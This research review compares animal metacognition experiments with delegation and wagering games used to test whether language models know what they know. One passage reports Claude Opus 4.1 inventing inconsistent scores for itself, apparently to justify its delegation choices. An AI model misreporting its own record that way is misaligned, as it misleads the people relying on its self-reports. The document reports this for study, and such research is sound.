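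Waiting time gives a finer measure of confidence than a choice between two bets, because a monkey can wait a little longer when it is a little more confident. However, the reward ends the wait after most correct answers, so researchers can't tell how long the monkey would have stayed. Cai and colleagues therefore used wrong answers and catch trials to analyze exact waiting times. They also calculated metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, over 20 days of testing on each task. It was reliably above zero in all four monkeys on both tasks. To check this result, the researchers randomly re-paired each monkey's answers with its confidence levels, and found that the real scores were higher than chance re-pairing would explain.

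Experimenters have tested chimpanzees in a similar way by delivering the reward away from where the animal answers. The chimpanzee has to decide whether to go there before it finds out if its answer was right. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021) report in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* that chimpanzees are more likely to set off after correct answers. These confidence movements need less training than bets because apes naturally go to where food is.

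### Why planning is a less direct test

Some birds and apes also prepare for future needs. Raby and colleagues (2007) found that western scrub jays stored food in a compartment where they had learned they would get no breakfast. Mulcahy and Call (2006) found that bonobos and orangutans would keep a tool for use many hours later. These animals must have some expectation about a future place, need or task, but they don't have to estimate what they know or how reliable their memory is. A jay could expect a compartment to be empty without judging how well it remembers where it stored its food.

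Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026), in *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, separated these two parts of planning. Four macaques chose between two displays of moving dots, then judged which way the dots in the chosen display were moving. In the blue display, all the dots moved together, so the judgement was easy, but a correct answer earned juice only 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the number of dots. In the white display, a correct answer always earned juice, but only 3% to 75% of the dots moved together, so the monkey could misjudge the direction. The chosen display turned by 90 degrees before the judgement, so the monkey could not work out the answer in advance.

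To choose well, a monkey therefore had to compare the odds set by the environment with its own chance of success. All four monkeys chose the white display more often when it was the better option. Across the full range of difficulty, one monkey did not tend to favor easier white displays, but all four did when the hardest displays were excluded from the analysis.

The moving-dots task is a better test of self-assessment than storing food, but an onlooker can still see how many of the dots are moving together. A monkey could use this public cue to learn how often each kind of display leads to a reward, without assessing its own ability.

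### Learned associations and public cues

Most objections to the animal experiments involve learning of this kind. If the difficult tests share a noticeable feature and rarely earn a reward, an animal can learn to avoid that feature. For the dolphin, Hampton proposed a transfer test with a new target of 3,100 hertz and other tones from 2,200 hertz upward. A dolphin that responded to its own uncertainty should immediately decline the new difficult tones, while one that had learned to avoid the old range would first have to learn which new tones to avoid.

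Monkeys can transfer metacognitive responses to new tests to some extent. Kornell's monkeys transferred their betting from perceptual tasks to memory tasks, and Hampton's used the option to decline tests with pictures that changed daily and with unfamiliar delays. *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) describes transfer between different kinds of task as at least weak. This suggests that monkeys don't depend entirely on cues from one kind of test, though they could still be using a cue that the tasks share.

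In 1998, Smith and colleagues found another way to remove visible cues. They showed monkeys a list of four random shapes and then asked whether a single shape had been on it. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items best. The two monkeys in the study declined tests on the middle items more often, although nothing about a shape on the screen revealed its place in the list. But one of them also often declined when the shape had not been on the list, even though he was good at recognizing those cases.

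Delayed feedback makes it harder to learn which trials tend to earn rewards. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman and colleagues gave people and monkeys a series of quite different tasks, and provided feedback only after each block of trials, in a rearranged order. Neither group could connect a reward with a particular answer, but both still declined the hardest trials.

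Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, remains unconvinced that transfer, delayed feedback or the comparison with forced tests, which the animal cannot decline, demonstrates metacognition. Crystal had helped run an experiment in which rats heard a noise lasting two to eight seconds and had to classify it as short or long. A right answer earned six pellets and declining the test earned three. The rats declined most often when the noise was of intermediate length, and the difference in accuracy between chosen and forced tests grew with difficulty. These results seemed to be good evidence of metacognition until Smith and colleagues published a model in 2008 that produced both of them without metacognition.

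In the model, the rat gets an imprecise impression of how long each noise lasts. If the noise seems very short, the rat is strongly attracted to the "short" lever, and if it seems very long, to the "long" lever. In between, neither lever is very attractive. Declining the test always earns something, so it has a small, constant attraction. The simulated rat chooses the most attractive option, so it declines mostly when the noise is of intermediate length. It is more accurate on the tests it takes because those noises gave it a clear impression. Crystal and Foote found that a version with fading memories could also reproduce Hampton's results, including those from trials with new delays and trials with no picture. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, reached a similar conclusion with a model that assumes only imprecise perception and a preference for the response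 that earns more.

These models are first-order in Fleming and Daw's sense, since the same signal determines both the answer and the decision to decline. But in the memory version, the signal is the strength of the animal's own memory, which an observer can't see. Hampton would call this signal private, and expects a perceived mental state to control behavior by the same rules as a light or a tone. An animal may therefore learn by ordinary association to decline when its memory is weak. The dispute is then whether responding to a weak memory counts as monitoring it.

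An animal's own behavior can provide public cues too. An animal that doesn't know the answer tends to hesitate or waver, and it could learn to decline whenever it does. Allritz and colleagues observed three chimpanzees that had learned the order of five pictures and then had to choose the earlier of two. All three wavered, moving their hands back and forth, more often when the choice was harder.

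If an animal must decide whether to take a test before seeing it, it cannot use hesitation over the answer as a cue. Otherwise, researchers can check whether response time explains the choices. Templer and colleagues found that monkeys took about 1.57 seconds to decline and 1.37 seconds to accept. The rate of declining varied with how far apart the pictures had been, but response times did not, so they could not explain that variation.

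Excluding cues such as an animal's own hesitation may set a higher standard for animals than for people. In an analysis of 4,089 people from 76 datasets, those who took longer to answer also tended to report lower confidence, with an average correlation of −0.24. Allritz and colleagues suggest that an animal's use of its own hesitation could also count as metacognitive. If researchers accept this, they need a different argument to show that the animal knows anything an observer could not know.

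### Competition between responses

An animal that knows the answer may respond before it has time to decline the test. An animal that doesn't know has no strong urge to choose any answer, which leaves more time for another action, such as pressing the third paddle or looking down a tube. An animal could therefore decline tests when it doesn't know the answer without evaluating its own knowledge.

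Separating the two responses in time removes the competition between them. Hampton's monkeys decided whether to take the test before it began, and Kornell's monkeys bet on their answers afterward. Templer's monkeys could see the two pictures while they decided, but touching the pictures had no effect until they had accepted the test.

In the tubes task, apes can look and choose during the same period, so it is harder to rule out competition between looking and the urge to grab the food. Call tested for this by varying the value of the food. If a strong urge to grab suppresses looking, apes should look less when the food is better. But they looked unnecessarily more often when the food was better, as a careful subject might when more is at stake. Subias and colleagues caution that apes may also simply enjoy looking at good food.

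### Risk, and knowing that one is uncertain

Peter Carruthers and a colleague offer an explanation that these controls don't address, in which the animal responds to the world or to a feeling without needing to think about its own mind. It might estimate the risk of each option and choose the safer one. It might also feel anxious when uncertain and take the safe reward to end the feeling, or feel curious when something is hidden and look for it.

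Changing the payoffs can show whether an animal is cautious in general, because a cautious animal will also decline more easy tests. It can't show where the animal's estimate of risk comes from. If the animal bases its estimate on a visible feature, checking whether its behavior transfers to new tests may reveal this. If it bases the estimate on how weak its memory is, it is using information about itself, whether or not it recognizes that the information is about itself.

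According to the psychologist Josef Perner, the main difficulty for behavioral tests is distinguishing being in a state from knowing that one is in it. A hungry animal can look for food without thinking that it is hungry. Similarly, an uncertain animal can hesitate and decline a test without knowing that it is uncertain. An animal that did know would behave the same way in most experiments, so declining a test doesn't show whether an animal knows that it is uncertain.

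Metacognitive illusions offer some evidence that confidence is more than a direct effect of knowing or not knowing. In an experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues, monkeys were more confident about high-contrast pictures than low-contrast ones, although contrast did not affect their accuracy. Subias and colleagues take this to mean that a monkey can know something and behave as if it did not. The result also means that a monkey's confidence can depend on how a picture looks, which is the kind of public cue that other experiments try to exclude.

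### When a fixed tendency pays as well

An animal may also decline every test, or none, because that is the best strategy. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, simulated individuals that each made 100 decisions between attempting a task and taking a certain payoff of 1. Success earned a reward $R$ and failure earned nothing. Each individual inherited a level of metacognition $M$, between 0 and 1, and a bias $B$, between −1 and 1. It estimated its chance of success as

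$$P_e = P_j + B, \qquad P_j \sim N(P_t,\ 1-M)$$

where $P_t$ is the true chance on that trial and $1-M$ is the standard deviation of the estimate. It attempted the task if $P_e R$ was greater than 1. Individuals with higher total payoffs left more offspring, but metacognition carried a cost of up to 20 points over a lifetime.

Suppose a success earns 2 points, declining earns 1, and the chance of success is 90% on half the trials and 10% on the rest. Always attempting the task and always declining both average 1 point per trial. An individual that can tell the trials apart can attempt the easy ones, for an average of 1.8 points, and decline the hard ones, for 1 point, which averages 1.4 points overall. Over 100 trials that is 40 points more, easily enough to make metacognition worthwhile. But if the chance of success is 25% on every trial, attempting the task averages only 0.5 points, so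 always declining is the best strategy and metacognition adds nothing.

In simulations where difficulty hardly varied, individuals evolved little metacognition and relied on a bias towards attempting easy tasks or declining hard ones. Metacognition evolved when difficulty varied widely. It evolved most strongly when success was rare on average but well rewarded, because it let individuals spot the occasional easy trial. When the task was easy and very well rewarded, individuals with different levels of metacognition did about equally well once their bias had adjusted.

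An animal that never declines a test may have poor metacognition, or it may be responding sensibly to the payoffs. Experimenters therefore need tests of varying difficulty, with rewards that make declining worthwhile on some tests but not others. Watson's model can't settle the dispute about which mechanism leads animals to decline, because Watson assumes that declining can be a valid measure of metacognition. Watson also notes that the results would probably be the same if individuals were estimating the size of the reward instead of their own chance of success.

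### Mixed results across species

In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays* (2025), Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues had seven birds watch an experimenter hide their favorite food under one of two red cups and then shuffle the cups. Each bird could lift one red cup, or opt out by lifting a blue cup for its second-favorite food. The experimenter moved the cups once on easy trials and three or four times on hard ones, with 44 trials of each kind.

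Three of the birds, Dolci, Jaylo and Poe, opted out on 71% to 75% of the hard trials, significantly more often than chance. When they chose a red cup on those trials, they were correct at least 80% of the time. The other four opted out on 14% to 43% of the hard trials and did not choose the correct cup significantly more often than chance.

The count of three depends on the definition of success. Another bird, Chinook, opted out on 7% of the easy trials and 43% of the hard ones. That is below the researchers' threshold, but it is the kind of correlation that Hampton's fourth criterion requires. The three successful birds could also have used a public cue, because they could see how many times the cups moved. The test had no forced trials, so it is difficult to tell whether these birds chose their trials well or were better at following the cups.

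The evidence on capuchin monkeys has long been mixed. They have repeatedly failed to look for missing information selectively, and in one experiment they rarely or never declined difficult judgements about the density of dots. But they have declined memory tests that they were likely to fail. Hampton reports that capuchins are much less likely than rhesus monkeys to behave metacognitively in the same situations. Watson suggests that a greater tolerance of risk may be one reason. If a capuchin's attempts usually succeed in the wild, it might do well enough by attempting most things, whether or not it can judge its own knowledge.

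The design of the test also affects the result. In one experiment, ten dogs rarely checked the contents of two boxes through a window, whether or not they had seen where the food was. In a later study, dogs could look through a gap in a fence before walking around it, and they looked more often when they hadn't seen the food hidden. An animal may have the ability but fail because the task is unnatural, as may have happened in early tests of whether dogs could keep track of hidden objects.

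### Disrupting confidence without disrupting performance

If the brain uses partly separate processes to make a judgement and to evaluate it, disrupting one might leave the other intact. Cai and colleagues tested this in two of their monkeys with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic pulse to briefly disturb activity in the brain tissue beneath it. They targeted an area of the prefrontal cortex called 46d and compared the results with sham stimulation.

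A pulse 100 milliseconds after the images appeared lowered both monkeys' metacognitive efficiency but had no detectable effect on their accuracy, speed or average waiting time. After sham stimulation, the monkeys waited longer on correct answers than on wrong ones, and each additional second of waiting was associated with 16% to 19% higher odds of a correct answer. After real stimulation, this relationship almost disappeared. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the monkeys' decisions had no such effect.

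The timing makes it unlikely that the pulse merely interfered with the act of waiting. It is also evidence against a simple model in which one signal controls the judgement and the wait in the same way. The pulse might still have disturbed a step that converts that signal into a waiting time, without affecting any knowledge the monkey had of its own uncertainty. Cai and colleagues also found that after stimulation, the monkeys waited less when they had responded slowly, whereas response time had no detectable relationship to waiting time in the earlier experiment. The monkeys may have lost a private cue to their uncertainty and begun to rely on their response time, which is a public cue.

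Subias and colleagues cite several studies in which interfering with monkeys' prefrontal cortex affected their judgements about their memory or perception differently from the memory or perception itself. Hampton describes an experiment in which giving monkeys a second task at the same time impaired their metacognitive judgements more than the judgements they were evaluating.

The 2026 experiments by Miyamoto and colleagues concern predictions rather than judgements already made. Using brain scans, the researchers linked one prefrontal area, 47/12o, to the odds set by the environment, and another, 45a, to the monkey's own chance of success. They then disturbed each area with ultrasound, and they conclude from both sets of results that the two areas specialize in these two kinds of prediction. This makes it less likely that the monkeys treat their own future performance as another feature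 of the environment. It does not settle Perner's question, since the brain could have a separate process for estimating success without the monkey knowing that the estimate is about itself.

### Combining the designs

Each design leaves different explanations open. Hampton assessed several experiments against three alternatives to introspection:

| Experiment | Cues in the surroundings | Cues from the animal's own behavior | Response competition |
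|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin declining difficult tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Apes and monkeys looking into tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Rats declining before a test of duration | Possible | Unlikely | Excluded |
| Monkeys betting after an answer | Excluded | Possible | Excluded |
| Monkeys declining before a memory test | Excluded | Unlikely | Excluded |

Hampton's 2001 experiment does best in this comparison, but the table doesn't include risk appraisal, and Crystal's response-strength models can reproduce Hampton's results. Subias and colleagues recommend testing the same species with several designs, because an explanation that fits the results of one design may not fit those of another. For example, an animal that bets after answering could be using its own hesitation as a cue, and letting it decline before the test largely removes that cue.

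An animal could still pass several designs by using a different trick for each. Subias and colleagues therefore also suggest having animals switch between tasks within a session, which would favor a general strategy over habits tied to one task. Crystal proposes that researchers simulate animals without metacognition on every new design to see whether they could pass it. Passing a single design is not enough to show metacognition, and passing several is convincing only if no simpler explanation fits all the results.

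## Letting the model pass a question to a teammate

The most direct way to give an AI system an animal opt-out test is to use the same task that animals are given. *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke, 2025) tried this with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and vision language models, which take images as well as text. Each system had to learn to tell apart two stimuli that were sometimes very similar. It received a reward for a correct choice and a punishment for a wrong one, and it could also decline to choose. The researchers measured how the rate of declining changed with the similarity of the stimuli, and found limited evidence that the systems monitored their own uncertainty.

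This is close to the test with the dolphin's third paddle, and the same objection applies, since an agent could simply learn which stimuli tend to bring punishment. Language models allow a different test, because an experimenter can explain the rules in the prompt and then ask hundreds of unrelated questions without revealing any results. Ackerman's Delegate Game does this, letting the model answer each question itself or leave it to a teammate.

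### The rules of the game

Before the game, the model answers every question in a baseline test. The game prompt opens with a record of 50 earlier questions from the same set. For each one, the model sees its own baseline answer and whether the teammate was right. It doesn't see whether its own answer was right or what the teammate answered. The teammate is fictitious, so the experimenter can set its accuracy. For example, a teammate with 40% accuracy gets 20 of the 50 questions right.

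The model then receives new questions and either answers each one or outputs the letter T to delegate it. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The record shows how good the teammate is, but the model has to estimate its own chances on each question. If the record also included the model's own results, the model could compare the two scores without assessing itself. The design meets Hampton's four criteria for animal tests, since the experimenter can check whether the model delegates the questions it got wrong at baseline.

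Ackerman gives two main reasons for including a teammate. First, the model gains nothing in the game by rating its confidence. Second, the teammate should make it less natural for the model to imitate a typical person. A model could guess from its training text which questions people find hard and base its decisions on that. But here it sees the teammate's results on similar questions, which may not match what it learned in training.

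Varying the teammate's accuracy also tests whether the models understand the game. Nearly all of them delegated more often when the teammate was more accurate. This sensitivity did not depend on a model's size or overall performance.

The questions came from two public collections. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions on many topics. The two collections differ in both subject and answer format, so a difference in results could have come from either. Ackerman therefore made a second version of each:

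| | Four options | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA | GPSA |
| Factual knowledge | SimpleMC | SimpleQA |

The experiments used 447 GPQA questions and 500 from SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 wrote plausible wrong options for SimpleMC, the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Three models from other developers judged short answers that did not exactly match the reference answer, and the analysis excluded any on which they disagreed. At baseline, the tested models averaged 48% on the multiple-choice sets and 23% on the short-answer sets.

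### What good delegation would achieve

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half, and its teammate is right 40% of the time on both halves. If the model always answers, the team scores 55%. If it always delegates, the team scores 40%. If it delegates only the half it is weak on, the team scores 90% on one half and 40% on the other, for an average of 65%. If it delegates a random half of the questions, the team would score 47.5% on average.

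The 65% score is 10 points higher than either player could get alone. This gain is the strictest measure of success in the game, because a model could match the better player's score just by working out who is better overall. The gain also depends on the choice of teammate. The model should delegate everything to a teammate who is right 95% of the time and nothing to one who is right 10% of the time. In both cases, as in Watson's simulations of animals, a fixed tendency is the best strategy, so the test can't reveal self-knowledge.

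A more sensitive measure is the correlation between the model's decision to answer and whether it answered correctly at baseline. In this example, delegating exactly the weak half gives a correlation of 0.70. The correlation can't reach 1 because the model gets some of its strong questions wrong and some of its weak ones right.

Now suppose the model delegates half of the questions but chooses them less well. It is right on 70% of the questions it keeps, and would have been right on 40% of those it delegates. The correlation is then 0.30. The team scores 70% on the questions the model keeps and 40% on those it delegates, or 55% overall, which is what the model would have scored by always answering. A model can therefore use some information about what it knows without improving the score.

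### Controlling for other signs of difficulty

Ackerman used partial correlation to control for surface cues, each of which corresponds to a simple rule the model might follow:

| Control | Question sets | Rule it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific domain or topic | All | Delegate certain subjects, such as chemistry |
| Difficulty as rated by people | Science | Delegate what people find hard |
| Type of answer | Factual | Delegate questions that ask for a number, for example |
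| Length of the question | All | Delegate long questions |
| Share of non-alphabetic characters | All | Delegate questions full of formulas or figures |
| Estimated share of college-educated people who would get it right | All | Delegate whatever looks obscure |

The estimate in the last row comes from the tested model itself, which chooses among seven ranges, from below 5% to above 80%. This is the broadest control because it can reflect anything that makes a question seem difficult for people, including features nobody thought to measure. But it requires token probabilities, so it was not available for several models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was the best player.

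The controls can remove too much as well as too little. If a model knows little chemistry, it may have a weaker confidence signal on chemistry questions, and delegating them would be a sensible use of that signal. Controlling for domain removes the effect of that signal along with the effect of any crude rule about chemistry. The partial correlations may therefore be too low where self-knowledge overlaps with the measured cues.

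### How well the models delegated

Ackerman tested 17 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all released between February 2024 and August 2025. For many of them, the partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer was positive and statistically significant. But it was never higher than about 0.3, and few models had a significant correlation on all four question sets. Newer and more capable models generally did better, although on SimpleMC the trend was not quite significant. The results were similar when some of the models played again with a different random selection of questions.

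The models did about equally well on factual and reasoning questions. People seem to know at once whether they remember a fact, but may have to work on a science problem before they know whether they can solve it. They might therefore do better on the factual questions, but no human volunteers have played the game.

To do well on this measure, a model must have a confidence signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and must act on that signal. Baseline entropy allows a fairer test of whether the model acts on its uncertainty, because delegating a high-entropy question is reasonable even if the model's top answer happened to be right. Most of the models with available token probabilities had significant partial correlations between entropy and delegation on both multiple-choice sets. The highest was nearly 0.5.

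Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with the model delegating more of the questions it was better at. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on such questions at baseline.

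The baseline test is also an imperfect guide to what a model knows during the game. Models changed their baseline answer on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer. Nothing in the game gave them a reason to change, so the new wording of the prompt probably influenced their answers, and it may have influenced their confidence too. When Ackerman excluded the questions with changed answers, the advantage of newer models shrank but did not disappear.

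Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model whose team scored higher than the better of the two players would have scored alone. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than the better player.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues contrast Ackerman's findings with studies concluding that models are still far from making effective confidence judgements. The two conclusions are compatible. Over hundreds of questions, a correlation of 0.3 is good evidence that decisions depend on something related to knowledge, but a poor guide to whether the model should answer any particular question.

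### Weak self-knowledge or reluctance to delegate

A model may delegate badly because it has little information about what it knows. It may also have that information but be too reluctant, or too willing, to give up a question. Correlations don't fully separate these problems, because a model that almost never delegates provides few decisions to analyse. Ackerman therefore used a separate measure of bias:

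$$\text{bias} = F_a \times t - F_d \times (1 - t)$$

Here $F_a$ is the share of questions the model answered after getting them wrong at baseline, $F_d$ is the share it delegated after getting them right at baseline, and $t$ is the teammate's accuracy. A positive value means the model answered too often. Wrong answers count more when the teammate is strong, and needless delegations count more when the teammate is weak. In the earlier example, always answering gives a bias of 0.18, always delegating gives −0.33, and delegating only the weak half gives −0.04, which is close to neutral.

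This measure has a flaw, because a model whose confidence is badly calibrated can make many mistakes of one kind without being reluctant to delegate. A second measure therefore replaces correctness with the model's top token probability at baseline. For example, if the teammate is right half the time and the model answers a question with a top probability of 0.3, the gap of 0.2 counts towards answering too much. If the model delegates a question with a top probability of 0.9, the gap of 0.4 counts towards delegating too much. The score is the total for answering too much minus the total for delegating too much, divided by their sum, which gives −0.33 for these two questions.

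Several models had a strong bias, and some were very reluctant to delegate even when the record showed that the teammate had never been wrong. The four OpenAI models answered questions themselves significantly too often in all but one combination of model, subject and answer format. GPT-5 was the most extreme, and its reluctance may explain its mediocre correlations. An interim report on the same project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also delegated too little, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much.

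The interim report also shows how a bias toward answering or delegating can hide a model's self-knowledge. The researchers first counted a model as successful if it was more accurate on the questions it chose to answer than it had been on the whole set at baseline. Eight of 11 models passed this test on GPQA, but only two did on SimpleQA. GPT-4o failed on SimpleQA because it answered too often, and Claude Haiku 3 and Sonnet 3 because they delegated too often. DeepSeek's model changed too many right answers to wrong ones. When the researchers instead correlated each model's decisions with its baseline correctness, most models did significantly better than chance on all four question sets.

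Some models explained their decisions when the instructions did not strictly limit them to a short answer. Grok 3 delegated several questions to a teammate who had been right on only 5 of 50, and added what it would have answered itself. On SimpleQA, these answers often matched its baseline answers, especially where its baseline probability had been high, so it apparently delegated even when it had an answer available.

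Claude Opus 4.1's explanations suggest a different problem. It kept fairly good track of the teammate's score but sometimes made up its own, which the record did not show. It claimed 11 correct answers out of 50 in one explanation and 32 in another. Ackerman suggests that it may have adjusted these scores to fit its decisions. These self-reports don't establish why the model delegated, but such inconsistent reasons are unlikely to have guided its choices well.

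*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and action in 16 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Wang measured each model's accuracy in eight domains, then gave it two-part tasks that required skills from different domains. The model could do each part itself or, in some versions, use a tool or ask for human review. On average, the models attempted and failed 60% of the parts in their weak domains. Telling them their own scores did not significantly reduce this rate, but it fell to 14% when a separate program used the scores to restrict what the models could attempt.

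That last result is partly due to how failure was measured. Wang did not count delegated parts as failures, so the program could lower the failure rate even by sending away work that the model would have done correctly. The finding that models did not improve when told their scores is more informative, because the scores should have helped if the models had only lacked information about their weak domains.

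### Playing without a teammate

Ackerman also tried a simpler version, the Pass Game, in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and a pass scores zero. The model should therefore answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. In the Delegate Game, the threshold is instead the teammate's accuracy, which the model has to work out from the teammate's record.

The overall results were similar when the models passed instead of delegating, but they relied more on how difficult a question looked. The model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get a question right predicted passing better than delegating, with an AUROC 0.07 higher. Baseline entropy predicted delegating better than passing by 0.036, but the difference was not quite significant. Having a teammate therefore seems to reduce the models' reliance on surface cues slightly.

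*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports the same general pattern of over- and underconfidence in the Pass Game, where there is no teammate. When models delegate too much or too little, the cause is therefore more likely to be how they estimate their own chances of being right, or how certain they need to be before they answer, than a misjudgment of the teammate.

### Comparing decisions with stated confidence

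The game would be unnecessary if asking a model for its confidence worked as well. To compare the two, Ackerman asked every model with available token probabilities to estimate its chance of getting each question right. The model chose one of eight ranges, from below 5% to above 90%, before it answered.

In most cases, these ratings were more closely related to surface cues than the game decisions were, after controlling for baseline entropy. The decisions were usually more closely related to entropy than the ratings were, after controlling for surface cues. This supports using the game, at least for these models, because they seem to have relied more on something connected to their own uncertainty when they had to choose than when they rated their confidence, which seems to have depended more on how hard the question looked.

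The game prompt also contained 50 earlier questions with the model's own answers, while the rating prompt contained only the new question. Some of the game's advantage could come from this extra material. Including the same earlier questions and answers in both prompts would show whether making a decision matters in itself.

### Separating the decision from the answer

On multiple-choice questions, the response competition that Hampton identified in some animal tests could also explain a model's choices in the Delegate Game. The model outputs either an answer letter or T to delegate, so these tokens compete for the same position. Suppose T always has a score of 3. On a question the model knows, one letter might score 5, and the model answers. On a question it doesn't know, each letter might score 2, and the model outputs T. It would then delegate when uncertain without evaluating its own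 knowledge. The simulated rats in the 2008 model by Smith and colleagues declined tests in much the same way.

To remove this competition, Ackerman separated the two responses in time, as Hampton did with monkeys. Some models first output only a choice to answer or delegate. If a model chose to answer, it then received the question again and answered it.

The models generally still delegated more often when their baseline entropy had been high, but the correlations were lower than in the original game. Competition may therefore have contributed to the original results without fully explaining them. The correlations may also have dropped because the awkward two-step instructions confused the models. In addition, the experiment included only models that had done well in the main game, and some of those earlier scores may have been high by luck.

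The decision-only version still does not show what the decision depends on. Kumaran and colleagues test this more directly by changing a model's internal confidence signal and observing whether the model abstains more or less often.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a run of the Delegate Game on models released in 2026. The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025. Ackerman's poster for a 2026 machine-learning conference lists tracking new models as future work. The trend among older models suggests that current ones would do better. A new run might need harder questions, because if a model makes too few mistakes, researchers can't tell whether it delegates the right questions.

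In the closest follow-up, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, the same researcher (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a different game. The model reads a story in which it and other characters enter and leave a room and move objects between containers. It then learns that it will have to name the contents of one container. It can pass or give up half a point to ask a teammate, and a correct answer earns one point. If the model was in the room for the final change, it should pass. If it left while others stayed behind, the contents may have changed, and it should ask.

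Models that had to respond without written reasoning did no better than chance at tracking their own knowledge, and newer ones did no better than older ones. The most recent of them did match people at tracking what a teammate knew. When models could reason in writing first, several recent ones also matched people at tracking their own knowledge.

The scoring may have made the models look worse than they are. Asking leaves the team with half a point, while passing earns a full point if the contents have not changed. So a model that expects objects to stay where they are should pass, but the game counts this as a mistake. A control experiment suggests that the scoring isn't the whole explanation. When Ackerman asked six models direct questions about who knew what, with no points at stake, they were right 95% of the time about the teammate but only 62% of the time about themselves.

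This game also tests a different ability from the Delegate Game. The model has to infer from a story that it missed something, which anyone who read the story could also infer, whereas in the Delegate Game it has to judge whether it knows something from training. Failure in the story game therefore doesn't mean that newer models would delegate poorly, but it suggests that they may improve at one kind of self-knowledge and not another.

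*Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) showed how easily text can influence delegation in newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. After a model reasoned about a question, the researchers added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of its reasoning. The model then continued and could either answer or call a tool. Across nine small and medium-sized open models on two tasks, the median difference in tool use between the two sentences was 21 percentage points. For the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was between 53 and 70 points.

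The inserted sentence was unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem. A model with good self-knowledge could have followed it when appropriate and ignored it otherwise. But in the typical case, only 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, about 2 percentage points more than random changes would have produced. The models seem to have treated the sentence as their own conclusion and acted on it. They may still have had a confidence signal, but it did little to protect them from a misleading sentence. This suggests that a reasoning model's decision to delegate may depend heavily on what it happens to write about its confidence.

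Training can improve delegation considerably. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. They had each model attempt every problem five times to find out which ones it could solve. They then scored its choices from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to problems it should solve and problems it should delegate. On mathematics, the four models from the Qwen3 family scored between 0.49 and 0.53 before training. A model that can solve 82% of the problems would score about 0.45 by attempting all of them.

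The researchers then rewarded the models for correct choices about whether to delegate, regardless of the answer they would have given to the problem. Qwen3-4B's score on mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.80, with no loss in its ability to solve problems. Another version of the same model, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79% of its choices were correct, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem. Delegating at the right overall rate is therefore not evidence that a model knows which questions to delegate.

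The rewarded models also did well on some kinds of problems that were not in their training. They may have learned to use an internal confidence signal, or they may have learned only which problems they tend to get wrong. Ordinary post-training could produce either skill, so it is hard to tell why newer models do better at the Delegate Game.

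## Letting the model bet on its answers

When a model passes or delegates, the experimenter doesn't see the answer it would have given at that moment and has to rely on the baseline test. Wagering avoids this problem because the model answers every question and then stakes points on being right. Depending on the payoffs, the size of the stake might also show degrees of confidence, which a choice between answering and passing can't.

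### What a bet can reveal

Suppose a risky option earns $a$ points for a right answer and loses $b$ for a wrong one, while a safe option always earns $c$. If the chance of being right is $p$, the risky option earns $pa - (1-p)b$ points on average. This is more than $c$ when

$$p > \frac{b+c}{a+b}$$

The monkeys could take a certain +1 or bet on their answer, for +3 if it was right and −3 if it was wrong. Betting has the higher expected value only when the chance of being right is above about 67%, so a single choice shows only which side of that cutoff the subject's confidence is on. Raising the penalty from 3 to 9 would move the cutoff to about 83%, and an experimenter could locate the subject's confidence more precisely by repeating the question with different penalties.

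It might seem simpler to let the subject choose its own stake. But at even odds, where a stake of $s$ is either won or lost, the average gain is

$$ps - (1-p)s = s(2p-1)$$

If the probability $p$ that an answer is right is above one half, every extra point staked adds to the average gain. A risk-neutral bettor, which cares only about its average gain, should therefore stake the maximum whether it is 55% or 95% confident. If a subject's stakes rise gradually with its confidence, the pursuit of points alone can't explain it. The subject may be cautious, like gamblers who follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth of their money by staking a fraction $2p-1$ of it on an even bet. Or a language model may have learned from its training text that people stake more when they feel more confident.

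Charging a fee that grows with the stake solves the problem. Let the stake run from 0 to 1, and let the subject receive $s - s^2/2$ if it is right and $-s - s^2/2$ if it is wrong. The average gain is then $s(2p-1) - s^2/2$, which is highest at $s = 2p-1$:

| Chance of being right | Best stake at even odds | Best stake with the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.5 |
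| 95% | 1 | 0.9 |

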